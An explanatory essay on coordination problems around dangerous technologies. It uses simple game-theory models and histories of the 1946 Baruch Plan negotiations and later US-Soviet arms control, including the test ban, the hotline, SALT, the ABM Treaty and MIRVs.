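# Coordination problems and catastrophic technology, and whether they grow harder over time

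## What a coordination problem is, and what "harder" would mean

In a coordination problem, each party acts in its own interest and so helps bring about an outcome that all of them would prefer to avoid. Overfishing is a familiar case. Every boat gains from a bigger catch, but together the boats deplete the fish stocks. Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and very capable artificial intelligence (AI) create the same pattern with far more at stake. Each could give an advantage to whoever gets ahead, and each could do catastrophic damage if everyone pursues that advantage at once. Since 1945 governments, scientists and companies have repeatedly tried to agree on restraint, with mixed results.

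One claim about these efforts is that technology both raises the stakes and makes agreement harder. Bostrom set out a related idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that some future invention may devastate any civilization without much stronger policing and global governance than ours. It is easy to believe that technology raises the stakes, since a failed agreement does more harm when the weapon or machine is more powerful. The claim that technology makes agreement harder is bolder and needs a definition of "harder". A small game is a good place to start looking for one.

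### One table, two games

A race is a competition to obtain a technology first, in which a party that slows down for safety falls behind. Suppose two rival states, A and B, could each build a dangerous new technology. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. The numbers below show how good each result is for the two states, with A's number first.

| | B holds back | B races |
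|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing gets A one more point either way, so A races, and B does the same for the same reason. They finish with 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is best for each side whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

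The 4 might instead be 2.5 if the technology turns out to be a poor weapon, so that having it alone is worth less. If B races, A still does better by racing, 2 against 1. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, 3 against 2.5. The game has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back and both sides racing, because neither side can gain by changing course alone. This is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it does not. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while each could leave to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the story to show how states that share a first choice can still fail to reach it.

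Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, to A, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Holding back is better only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that are each 60% confident in the other will therefore both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Doubt also spreads because, as Jervis observed, a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others a reason to leave, which gives him a better reason to leave first.

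The two games also need different remedies. In a stag hunt, assurance may be enough, since evidence that raises each side's confidence from 60% to 70% changes the result. Assurance does not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because A gains by racing even when it is certain that B will hold back. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did, but states have no higher authority to impose it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, attributed this problem to states' inability to hand over final control of their conduct, which leaves them unable to guarantee their promises.

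Some failures to agree are not coordination problems. If A expects to win the race and values mutual racing at 3.5, above the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, the two sides have not missed a bargain that both would prefer. Oye calls this Deadlock and, following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, advises analysts to rule it out before asking why rivals failed to cooperate. Analysts can't tell from a collapsed negotiation alone which game the parties were playing.

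A description of the risk does not determine which game the parties are playing. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks to six simple games. The 604 entries that involved strategic interaction fitted about three games each on average, though the matching was deliberately generous, which pushes that figure up. Still, the paper's rough guide classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and the same companies could easily be in both.

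### The security dilemma and arms control

A state may race without wanting any advantage. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe and provoke them to do the same. Jervis pointed out that a householder can put bars on the windows without endangering others, but a navy large enough to protect British shipping was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Before the First World War, the British saw clearly that Germany's new fleet threatened them, but they often missed that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

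He also found a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considers what happens if Britain builds alone, if Russia builds alone and if both build, and it favours building. It omits the fourth box in the table, in which neither side builds.

Leaders who don't see the dilemma make it worse, because they assume the rival knows their weapons are defensive and take any objection as proof of hostile plans. A government can also see the dilemma where it is absent. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s mistook Hitler, an aggressor, for an insecure ruler with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War.

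Arms control is military cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The usual form of the idea comes from *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They wrote that the military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of the arms competition, and containing the violence if war comes.

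That idea was stranger in 1961 than it is now. Even committed cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things. Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that Schelling and Halperin went further by finding a common interest in military policy itself, where most people had assumed the conflict was sharpest. Their main example was surprise attack. If striking first gives a great advantage, a peaceful state may attack because it expects to be attacked, and its rival may do the same. Each side is then safer if the other's missiles can survive a first strike, and some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first printed in 1960, presented such cooperation as a way to improve a country's military position.

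Arms control in this sense may leave the number of weapons unchanged, as *The Future of Arms Control*, also from 1961, acknowledges. Not every negotiator wants stability, either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament and one-sided advantage as other aims, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several aims at once. A signature on a treaty is therefore weak evidence of what a party wanted from it. The common interest can also be narrow. Jervis conceded that if one side is highly aggressive, good military policy and good arms control will often diverge, even though both sides still have reason to avoid all-out war.

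### Verification and commitment

Any agreement between rivals raises doubts about whether the other side is cheating now and whether it will cheat later. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, addresses the first doubt. The second concerns commitment, a party's ability to bind itself so that others can rely on what it will do. Inspectors can't settle this second doubt, because leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. According to Jervis, inspection can relieve the immediate worry and give warning of future trouble.

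In a stag hunt this helps by raising p. In a prisoner's dilemma it helps only if somebody acts on what the inspectors find, which requires the game to be repeated. Suppose A and B play the original game (the one with the 4) every year. Each holds back until it sees the other race, and then races every year after that. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's result compared with this year's. Lasting restraint is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 4 this year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good when w is one half or more.

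If the cheating goes unnoticed for a second year, the cheat collects 4 twice before the punishment starts, and w must be at least 0.71. Cooperation therefore requires more patience from everyone when detection is slow, and some people are less patient than others. Oye gives the example of leaders in their final term, who are likely to care less about later rounds than leaders who face re-election.

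A stricter requirement for repetition is that no round changes the game too much. Oye noted that when attackers have the advantage, a state considering a surprise attack is close to playing a single round, because the attack changes everything that follows. The same would be true of a race whose winner could permanently shut out its rivals, since they would have no later chance to punish cheating. Even where retaliation is possible, governments can struggle to match their conduct to a rival's. Arms manufacturers and defence planners, for example, tend to resist cancelling a weapon, including in response to a rival's restraint.

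When no one can enforce an agreement, a party usually commits itself by putting something at risk. A state can station troops on an ally's frontier, where they would suffer if it deserted the ally. A firm can buy machinery that is useless outside a particular partnership. But whoever does this becomes easier to exploit. A less risky method is to break one large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then check the last step before it takes the next, and a betrayal at any point does little harm.

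### Higher stakes and greater difficulty

The stakes of a coordination problem are how bad it is to fail, and its difficulty is how hard it is to reach an agreement and keep it. The two can move in opposite directions, as the stag hunt shows. In every row below, mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 2.5.

| | Both race | Left behind | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
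| Original stag hunt | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Racing together becomes worse | 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Being left behind becomes worse | 2 | 0 | 80% |

Both altered versions raise the stakes, but agreement becomes easier when the extra damage falls on two sides that race together and harder when it falls on a side that held back alone. This supports Jervis's view that conditions are best for cooperation when a state loses little if others cheat it but a great deal if the whole arrangement breaks down. Whether a more dangerous technology makes agreement harder therefore depends on who suffers the damage and whose choice led to it. Formal models of races also add to the table a probability of disaster that depends on how the parties behave.

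Greater danger can also create a new problem. If the value of mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 2 to 0.5, below the 1 that goes to the side left behind, A would rather hold back when it is sure that B will race. This is the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who head straight for each other. Fear of a crash gives both drivers a reason to swerve, but also a reason to look reckless, because each gains if he convinces the other that he won't swerve.

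### Five measures of difficulty

No single number captures how hard an agreement is. Most of what matters in the games above comes down to five questions:

- How many parties must hold back? If one racer is enough to ruin the restraint and each of the others is independently 95% reliable, the two-thirds confidence that the original stag hunt requires is gone once there are eight others.
- What does one gain by cheating? A few hidden bombs are worth more in a world without any than in a world with thousands.
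- How visible is cheating? A missile silo can show up in a satellite photograph, whereas a vaccine plant and a germ-weapons plant may use the same equipment.
- How much time is there to react? After the Napoleonic Wars, in Jervis's example, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, while Austria would by then have been in grave danger.
- Can anyone compensate those who lose by the agreement? A country that would have to close an export industry may sign if the others help to pay for a replacement.

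A new technology may worsen some of these and improve others. For example, better satellites can expose more cheating while cheaper equipment lets more people cheat. Every case that follows, from atomic energy in 1946 to the present race in AI, can be assessed on all five. The bolder claim holds only if those assessments get worse as technology advances.

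## The failed plan to put atomic energy under international control, 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government did not expect that to last. In November 1945 it had joined Britain and Canada in declaring that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. In January the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of control. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, called in five consultants. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led them. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They finished in less than eight weeks, and their plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

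### Why inspectors would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a system in which nations promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked would fail. Most people had this system in mind at the time, and the consultants had started with it too. Uranium goes through much the same steps on its way to a power station as to a bomb, so an inspector at a mine or a reactor would have to find out what the operators intended to do with the product.

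Inspection would take a great many inspectors. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300, and they would have to monitor people as well as meters, including the whereabouts of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that capable people would want such a dreary job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind and be unable to look for factories that worked on principles they didn't know.

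They worried most about national rivalry. If each country ran its own mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of preparing to convert them to make weapons, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. This is the security dilemma again, since the treaty would increase the fear it was supposed to reduce.

### An authority that owns the dangerous plants

International control looked feasible because atomic energy depended on uranium, the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only in special geological conditions, so whoever controlled the ore could control every later stage of production.

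The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit, run the mines and refineries, and operate all the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium in dangerous quantities. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including making radioactive tracers for medicine, running small research reactors and building some kinds of power station.

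This changes what an inspector has to prove. If a country opens a uranium mine under a simple ban on bombs, the mine is legal and other governments must discover where the ore goes, whereas under the Authority the mine itself is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "red light". They admitted that a country might hide a single site, but they did not believe it could hide the whole chain from mine to bomb on a scale large enough to threaten anyone. The Authority's engineers, working in many countries, would also learn a lot about what was happening around them without formally inspecting anything.

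A government might still seize the plants on its own soil, and the Authority could not fight off a large country. The consultants therefore planned to place similar plants and stockpiles in other countries, so that a seizure would give nobody a lead. In 1946 the big plants were all in the United States, so the rest of the world could rely only on American good intentions.

The weakest part of the scheme was its reliance on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought national power stations could use this fuel safely. They conceded that a skilled country could remove the denaturant, but guessed that it would need two or three years to turn one reactor's fuel into a few weapons. Within two weeks of publication, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had convened scientists to review the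 idea, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) explains that denaturing was always speculative and has not worked out. The mistake would not have made the system unworkable, because the Authority would have kept the mines and production plants. But without denaturing, the international monopoly would have covered much more than the roughly half of atomic power that the consultants expected, and governments and companies would have had less reason to like the plan.

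### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and to conservatives, to present an American plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its control over uranium and the scattering of plants across the world. Its main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council could each veto ordinary United Nations sanctions, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters because there would be little time to act. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

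Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, including by declaring war, whatever the result of a United Nations vote. Their argument is hard to answer, because war was the only serious penalty for a great power, with or without the clause removing the veto. But under that clause, the Soviet Union would have given up its formal protection in an organisation dominated by the United States and its allies. Baruch had also praised the clause so loudly at home that he could not easily trade it away.

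Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. His order of steps was closer to the earlier report's than this suggests, since Barnard and colleagues had also wanted the Authority to begin by finding and controlling raw materials. In the covering letter to their report, Acheson's committee said that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but left the date to Washington. Baruch specified that the country would stop making bombs, and dispose of its existing ones, only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

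### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country's own laws would set the penalties for violations, and the veto would remain. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that states kept the agreement. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he argued that no country or group of countries could keep the secret for ever. But only the United States had atomic bombs, so his treaty would have required it to disarm before anyone had inspected the Soviet Union.

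The two sides agreed that the bomb should be banned but disagreed about what had to be in place first. The control proposals that Gromyko relayed by telegram on 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946) treated a ban as essential but insufficient by itself.

On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The margin meant little because the Commission could only make recommendations. It sent its report the next day to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan needed Soviet agreement in any case, since an authority that was supposed to own the world's uranium could hardly work if it excluded Soviet territory.

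### Who would be exposed, and when

The hardest problem was the order in which each side would give up what protected it. The first four rows below combine the stages in the Acheson-Lilienthal report with Baruch's conditions, and the last row shows Gromyko's plan.

| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | Who is exposed if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Some theoretical knowledge | Little | The United States, slightly |
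| Authority founded, uranium survey begins | Most remaining scientific knowledge, but no bombs or plants | The location of its uranium, and access to its territory | The Soviet Union, heavily |
| Authority takes over production | Its plants and the know-how to run them | Plants of its own | The United States, increasingly, as its lead shrinks |
| Bombs go | Its monopoly | The right to build a bomb | Either side, if the other seizes plants or has cheated |
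| Gromyko's first three months | All its bombs | A bomb it does not yet have | The United States, heavily |

The American risk in the first row was modest. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures needed for negotiation might save a well-equipped country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The Soviet risk in the second row was much greater. American planners in the late 1940s had great difficulty choosing targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and a uranium survey would have helped them. An attack was a real danger, since several American generals favoured using force before Moscow had a bomb. If Washington withdrew after the survey, it would keep both its arsenal and the information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace had made the same complaint to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union held two cards, American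 ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Gromyko's plan only reversed the two sides' positions, because once the American bombs were gone, a hidden Soviet programme could have produced the only atomic weapons in the world. Stalin would have seen inspections thorough enough to rule that out as a threat to his security and perhaps to his regime. Zaidi and Dafoe draw here on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because the monitoring one side needs would leave the other too exposed.

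Dividing a bargain into small steps usually reduces this kind of risk, because a country can stop partway through, for example while transferring a factory. It works badly for information, because a country can't take back a map of its uranium deposits after sharing it, and the United States could not take back physics it had already explained.

The order of steps would have been fairer if the United States had stopped making bombs on the day the survey began, a possibility the covering letter had left open. In its first detailed attack on Baruch, *Pravda* asked why American production should continue through most of the process. But a halt would have been a bigger sacrifice for Washington than most officials knew. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 available bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. Stopping production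 would have frozen the arsenal at almost nothing, and proving the halt would probably have required revealing its size.

### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They also warn that one episode is weak evidence for general lessons. It is still useful to separate the causes, because they point to different remedies.

Stalin had fully committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, which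 sounds like what Oye called Deadlock. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way when he does not trust the other player, so Gromyko's testimony fits both games. Stalin's refusal of inspectors is better evidence for Deadlock, since it would have blocked even a sincere American offer.

Accounts differ on whether Washington wrote its terms to be refused. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite as an alternative view, sees Baruch's plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a later study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls it "an early, serious attempt". Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch wanted to be more than a messenger for other people's ideas, to protect the United States if Moscow reneged, and perhaps to keep business in the nuclear industry. They also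 find that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope, and both it and the Soviet side were negotiating for propaganda. Baruch made refusal easier to justify, but he probably did not cause it. Gentler terms might have failed too, since the Acheson-Lilienthal version also called for early surveys and late disarmament, and would have had an international body own mines inside the Soviet Union.

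Historians disagree about the effect of espionage. Katherine Sibley argues that the discovery of Soviet atomic spying undermined American trust, while Gregg Herken, the historian on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, doubts that it had much effect on policy. Espionage may have done more damage by making Washington's offer to disclose scientific knowledge early less valuable to Moscow, which already had some of that knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the bomb project, had passed information to the Soviets, and their secret police had printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the official American account of how the bomb was made.

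Secrecy also delayed serious planning for control of the bomb until after Hiroshima, because few officials knew the bomb existed. Even so, lack of time is the least convincing explanation for the plan's failure in 1946. *The Manhattan Project* reports that in September 1944 the government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, more than two and a half years after the Commission's vote, and the Soviet position had barely changed in between.

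Starting negotiations earlier might have helped more than extending the deadline. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the project and open negotiations before the bomb was ready. Roosevelt came to think Bohr might be a security risk. Zaidi and Dafoe think Roosevelt, had he lived, would probably have handled atomic diplomacy differently from Truman. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko are less hopeful about Roosevelt, since they believe Truman was more inclined to cooperate with Moscow when he took office than Roosevelt had been at the end of his presidency. Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy himself, and Vladislav Zubok speculates that his successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

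### Was 1946 the easiest moment?

Atomic energy was probably physically easier to control in 1946 than it would be later. Only the United States had the bomb, it had only a handful, and the plants that made them were few and enormous. By 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads, and by 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested weapons. An international authority would have had more to find and take over with each new plant and stockpile. The political mood in 1946 was also unusual. The war had just ended, new international bodies were forming, and a plan for international ownership of a whole industry could become the basis of American policy.

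The bargaining was harder than it looks from those numbers. Only the United States had the bomb, so the two sides had no similar concessions to exchange, and one of them would be exposed whatever order the steps came in. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the conditions that might have made a symmetric deal easier to find. Later treaties between Washington and Moscow had that advantage, but they limited arsenals and did not try to abolish them.

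The plan's record on the five measures is therefore mixed. Very few parties had to hold back from building bombs, though every country with uranium would have had to admit the Authority. The gain from successful cheating was very large, because the plan aimed to leave no country with bombs of its own. Cheating would have been fairly visible if the Authority had ever operated, because any unauthorised mine or plant would itself have been a violation. The surprise of the Soviet test in 1949 doesn't refute this, since nobody had been allowed to inspect Soviet sites. Reaction time was tolerable by Baruch's estimate of about a year after a seizure, though secret preparation could have shortened it.

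Compensation was the worst of the five. The Authority could offer electricity, isotopes and perhaps payment for uranium reserves. But Washington wanted security in return for giving up its monopoly, and Stalin wanted his own bomb and a closed country. Neither the report nor Baruch's speech offered anything that could compensate either side.

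## Limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons, 1963 to 2026

The 1946 plan would have put the Soviet Union's uranium mines under the control of an international body. Washington and Moscow never signed anything as ambitious. In *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, Kimball and Boese describe the proposals of the early 1950s as mostly propaganda. The two governments first agreed to regulate their nuclear competition in 1963, and their last treaty expired in February 2026. Over that period they limited tests, missile launchers, a whole class of missiles and eventually warheads. They usually agreed to a limit only once both could check that it was being followed.

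### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached about 15 million. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the inhabitants of an atoll. *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how such accidents made testing a worldwide public issue.

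A ban on all tests depended on whether anyone could detect a secret one. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that other countries would record any nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that the vast Soviet landmass could hide all but the largest tests. Experts from both sides met in 1958 and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten at sea. They accepted that inspectors would have to visit some sites to find out whether a tremor came from an earthquake or a bomb. American underground tests then showed that their recommended methods for telling the two apart worked less well than the experts had believed.

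Moscow would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and Washington eventually lowered its demand to seven. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area the inspectors could search, which countries they would come from and which tremors justified a visit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspections would help spies, and he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon. So in July 1963 he ruled out even one inspection.

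The two countries and Britain had already suspended testing without a treaty in late 1958, and the pause lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States resumed underground testing within weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months in atmospheric testing.

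A partial ban did not require inspections, because both sides' existing equipment could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Soviet Union had refused a ban on atmospheric tests in 1961, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a choice between a full ban with inspections and a partial one without, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Khrushchev accepted the partial ban on 2 July 1963, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. It left underground tests legal unless their debris crossed a border.

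Debris from both countries' tests did cross borders. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the two governments avoided criticizing each other publicly over these possible breaches. In the repeated game described earlier, one violation ends cooperation for good, but Washington and Moscow kept their treaty partly by overlooking small violations.

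### The hotline, and the role of crises and luck

The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and threatened to invade. Messages between the two leaders travelled slowly. The Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one 3,000-word message from Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013).

On 20 June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct communications link. Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021) reproduces the agreement, which provided for teleprinters at each end, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a back-up radio circuit through Tangier. The red telephone of popular belief never existed. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) recounts that Moscow's first test message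 arrived in Russian that the American operators couldn't understand. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the Americans used the link to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean.

The hotline was easy to agree on because it required neither side to give up any weapons, and neither could gain much by cheating. It also gave both leaders more time to react in a crisis.

The crisis probably helped to produce both agreements, but it could easily have ended in war. A week after Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader that "this time we really were on the verge of war", according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). When Kennedy was weighing an attack, he did not know that 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, ready to resist an invasion, according to the writer Michael Dobbs, quoted in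 The Moscow Times (2012).

This makes the crisis poor evidence that danger reliably leads rivals to agree on limits. If it had led to nuclear war, there would have been no test ban to study. Crises can also end negotiations. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the test-ban talks collapsed and did not recover during Eisenhower's presidency.

Governments can draw the wrong lesson even from a crisis that ends well, as American security agencies did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev had secretly agreed that each side would withdraw missiles, but only a few White House aides knew about the deal. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* explains that the agencies therefore concluded that pressure had forced Moscow to back down. Khrushchev thought mutual concessions had settled the crisis.

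### Counting launchers from space

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's territory from orbit. Silos for long-range missiles are large, fixed in place and slow to build, so satellites had many chances to photograph them. This made a limit on launchers practical.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969 and led to two agreements, both signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, neither side could build more silos on land, and either could add submarine launchers only by retiring older ones. Both could modernise their launchers within set dimensions.

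Neither country sent inspectors to the other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) reports that the two sides used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. They also promised not to hide their weapons deliberately, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. Twelve years after shooting down the U-2, Moscow had formally agreed to let American satellites observe its weapons. It had much less to fear from satellites than from foreigners asking questions on the ground, and it had its own satellites over the United States.

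Photographs show a missile silo more clearly than they show its purpose. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, written from a sceptical standpoint, lists special silos for launch control among the alleged Soviet violations. The parties had set up a joint commission to discuss such questions in private, but discussion could not make ambiguous photographs clearer.

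### Why limiting missile defence could make both sides safer

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. These interceptors can be dangerous even though they kill nobody themselves, as the following simplified example shows.

Suppose A and B each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. A warhead fired at a silo has a 90% chance of destroying the missile inside. If A fires everything at B's silos, B still has about 100 missiles, enough to destroy A's cities. A therefore has a strong reason not to attack, and so does B. Now suppose A puts 100 interceptors around its cities, each able to stop one warhead.

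| | Warheads fired at A's cities | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first | 1,000 | 900 |
| B retaliates after A has attacked | 100 | 0 |

The interceptors hardly help A if it is attacked first, but they protect it completely if it strikes first. B can see this, whatever A says about its intentions. To be sure that 100 warheads still get through, B needs 200 of its missiles to survive A's attack. A's 1,000 missiles can destroy about 900, so B must own 1,100. A will regard the extra missiles as a threat, and if it builds enough of its own to aim one at every silo, B must build more again. If A keeps matching B in this way, B is secure only when each side has 2,000 missiles, so A's 100 interceptors can lead each side to build 1,000 more missiles. This is a security dilemma, and both sides can avoid it cheaply by agreeing to leave their cities undefended.

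Real interceptors often miss, so the example overstates their effect. A cautious government would still plan as if a rival's defences worked. Location matters too, because interceptors that protect silos help a country's missiles survive an attack, which makes striking that country first less attractive.

The treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed only small local ones. It also restricted large radars because, according to a State Department analysis, either side could have used them as the base of a nationwide system. Such radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so limiting them gave each side a long warning of any attempt to break out of the treaty.

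The dispute over missile defence has outlasted the ABM Treaty. In 1986 President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, but the talks broke down over Reagan's planned missile shield, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The United States left the treaty in 2002. China and Russia now object to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned defence system, on similar grounds. Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers* reported a joint statement in which they said it would upset the balance between offence and defence.

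### Several warheads on one missile

SALT I counted launchers because satellites could see them. The count was useful as long as one launcher meant roughly one warhead, but engineers had already learned to put several warheads on a missile and send each to a different target. The United States began deploying these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, in 1970 on the Minuteman III, which could carry three.

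In the earlier example, A and B have 1,000 missiles each. If both fit three warheads to every missile, each side's total rises from 1,000 to 3,000 warheads without any new silos. A can then fire two warheads at each of B's silos, which leaves B with about 10 missiles.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles A fires at B's silos | Warheads B has left | Warheads A has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
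| Three | 667 | 30 | 999 |

If each missile carries one warhead, A must use its whole force to attack and still faces 100 warheads in return. If each carries three, A can destroy nearly all of B's force and keep a third of its own. Multiple warheads therefore give each side more reason to strike first and more reason to fear that the other will. SALT I froze the number of launchers but allowed modernisation, so both sides could add warheads to their missiles without breaking the freeze.

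The negotiators knew about MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads at separate targets, because the Americans were deploying them before the agreement was signed, but the agreement did not limit them. A limit would have been hard to verify, because satellites cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The United States was also ahead in the technology and had less reason to give it up.

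Negotiators tried to limit MIRVs in the next round. A joint draft of November 1975 in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library has an article limiting them, but the accompanying American paper lists their verification as unresolved. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, if either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. This rule relied on test flights, which each country could watch, because neither could see how many warheads the other's deployed missiles carried. The US Senate never approved the treaty.

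### Inspectors on the ground

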